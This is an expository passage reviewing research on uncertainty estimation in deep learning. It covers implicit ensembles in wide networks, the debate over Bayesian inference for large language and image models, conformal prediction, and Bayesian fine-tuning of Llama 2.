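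Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that disagreement tends to vanish in larger models because a wide network itself acts like an ensemble. Kirsch first divided an explicit ensemble of 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve, and treated each group's average as a single member. The members disagreed less as the groups grew, as expected, because averaging twelve independent networks reduces the standard deviation of their predictions by a factor of about 3.5. The ensemble also got slightly worse at detecting house-number images.

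The average over all 24 networks is the same however they are grouped. The disagreement only moves inside the groups, where the measure no longer includes it. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that information has been lost or that the final prediction is overconfident.

Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST, increasing the networks' width from one ensemble to the next. Disagreement within the ensembles fell with width, while accuracy stayed about the same. Yet the ensembles of wider networks were slightly better at recognising clothing pictures as unfamiliar, which is evidence against a harmful loss of uncertainty.

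Kirsch looked for the hidden ensemble by masking parts of one wide network's weights to extract ten different subnetworks. These reproduced much of the disagreement of a real ensemble, but they were worse than the original network at detecting unfamiliar images. Splitting large pretrained image classifiers by image region gave mixed results. Kirsch acknowledges that these findings are consistent with internal averaging but don't prove it. None of the experiments used language models. If the explanation is right, though, a large model already has part of the benefit that averaging is meant to provide.

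### The dispute over large models

*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, a 2024 thesis, states the sceptical view that maximum likelihood scales to large networks and datasets but Bayesian inference does not. *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, a report by Fortuin, Khan and colleagues on a November 2024 seminar, summarises a talk in which Laurence Aitchison made a stronger claim about pretraining. He argued that when a model sees each training example only once, maximum likelihood is equivalent to Bayesian model averaging. The training loss then measures performance on new data, so memorising examples does not reduce it.

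This explains why pretraining causes so little overfitting, but "equivalent" seems too strong for a finite training run. Two runs from different random starts can still end with different predictions, and averaging those predictions can help. Aitchison also limited the claim to data used once and suggested Bayesian methods for fine-tuning, where models train on small data sets repeatedly.

Much of a language model's uncertainty comes from ambiguity in language and would remain even if we knew the best weights exactly, which gives sceptics another argument. Sommer and Rügamer concede that the benefit of epistemic uncertainty in open-ended generation is unclear. They see a better case for it when a language model acts as a classifier, for instance in triage or support for medical diagnosis, and they propose sampling only adapters or other small parts of the model.

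Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* that the emphasis on accuracy with large image and language data sets neglects uncertainty, scientific data, and tasks in which a model selects its own training examples or keeps learning over time. This is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but it shifts the question away from prediction at scale. A method can be valuable for small scientific data sets without improving a foundation model's predictions.

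Participants in the seminar debated whether Bayes' theorem is "broken" for large models and reached no consensus. Critics said that nobody holds meaningful beliefs about individual weights and that methods needing less computation can estimate uncertainty. One is conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to choose sets of answers that contain the right one at a specified rate. Defenders blamed poor implementations and pointed to updating pretrained models on small data sets.

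According to the seminar report by Fortuin and colleagues, participants accepted that other methods can sometimes quantify uncertainty, but saw updating a model on new data without retraining it from scratch as the benefit unique to Bayesian methods. Duffield and colleagues used a posterior this way when they fine-tuned Llama 2 on one book after another. Such a posterior guides training and needs no averaging afterwards, so the updated model can still predict in a single pass.
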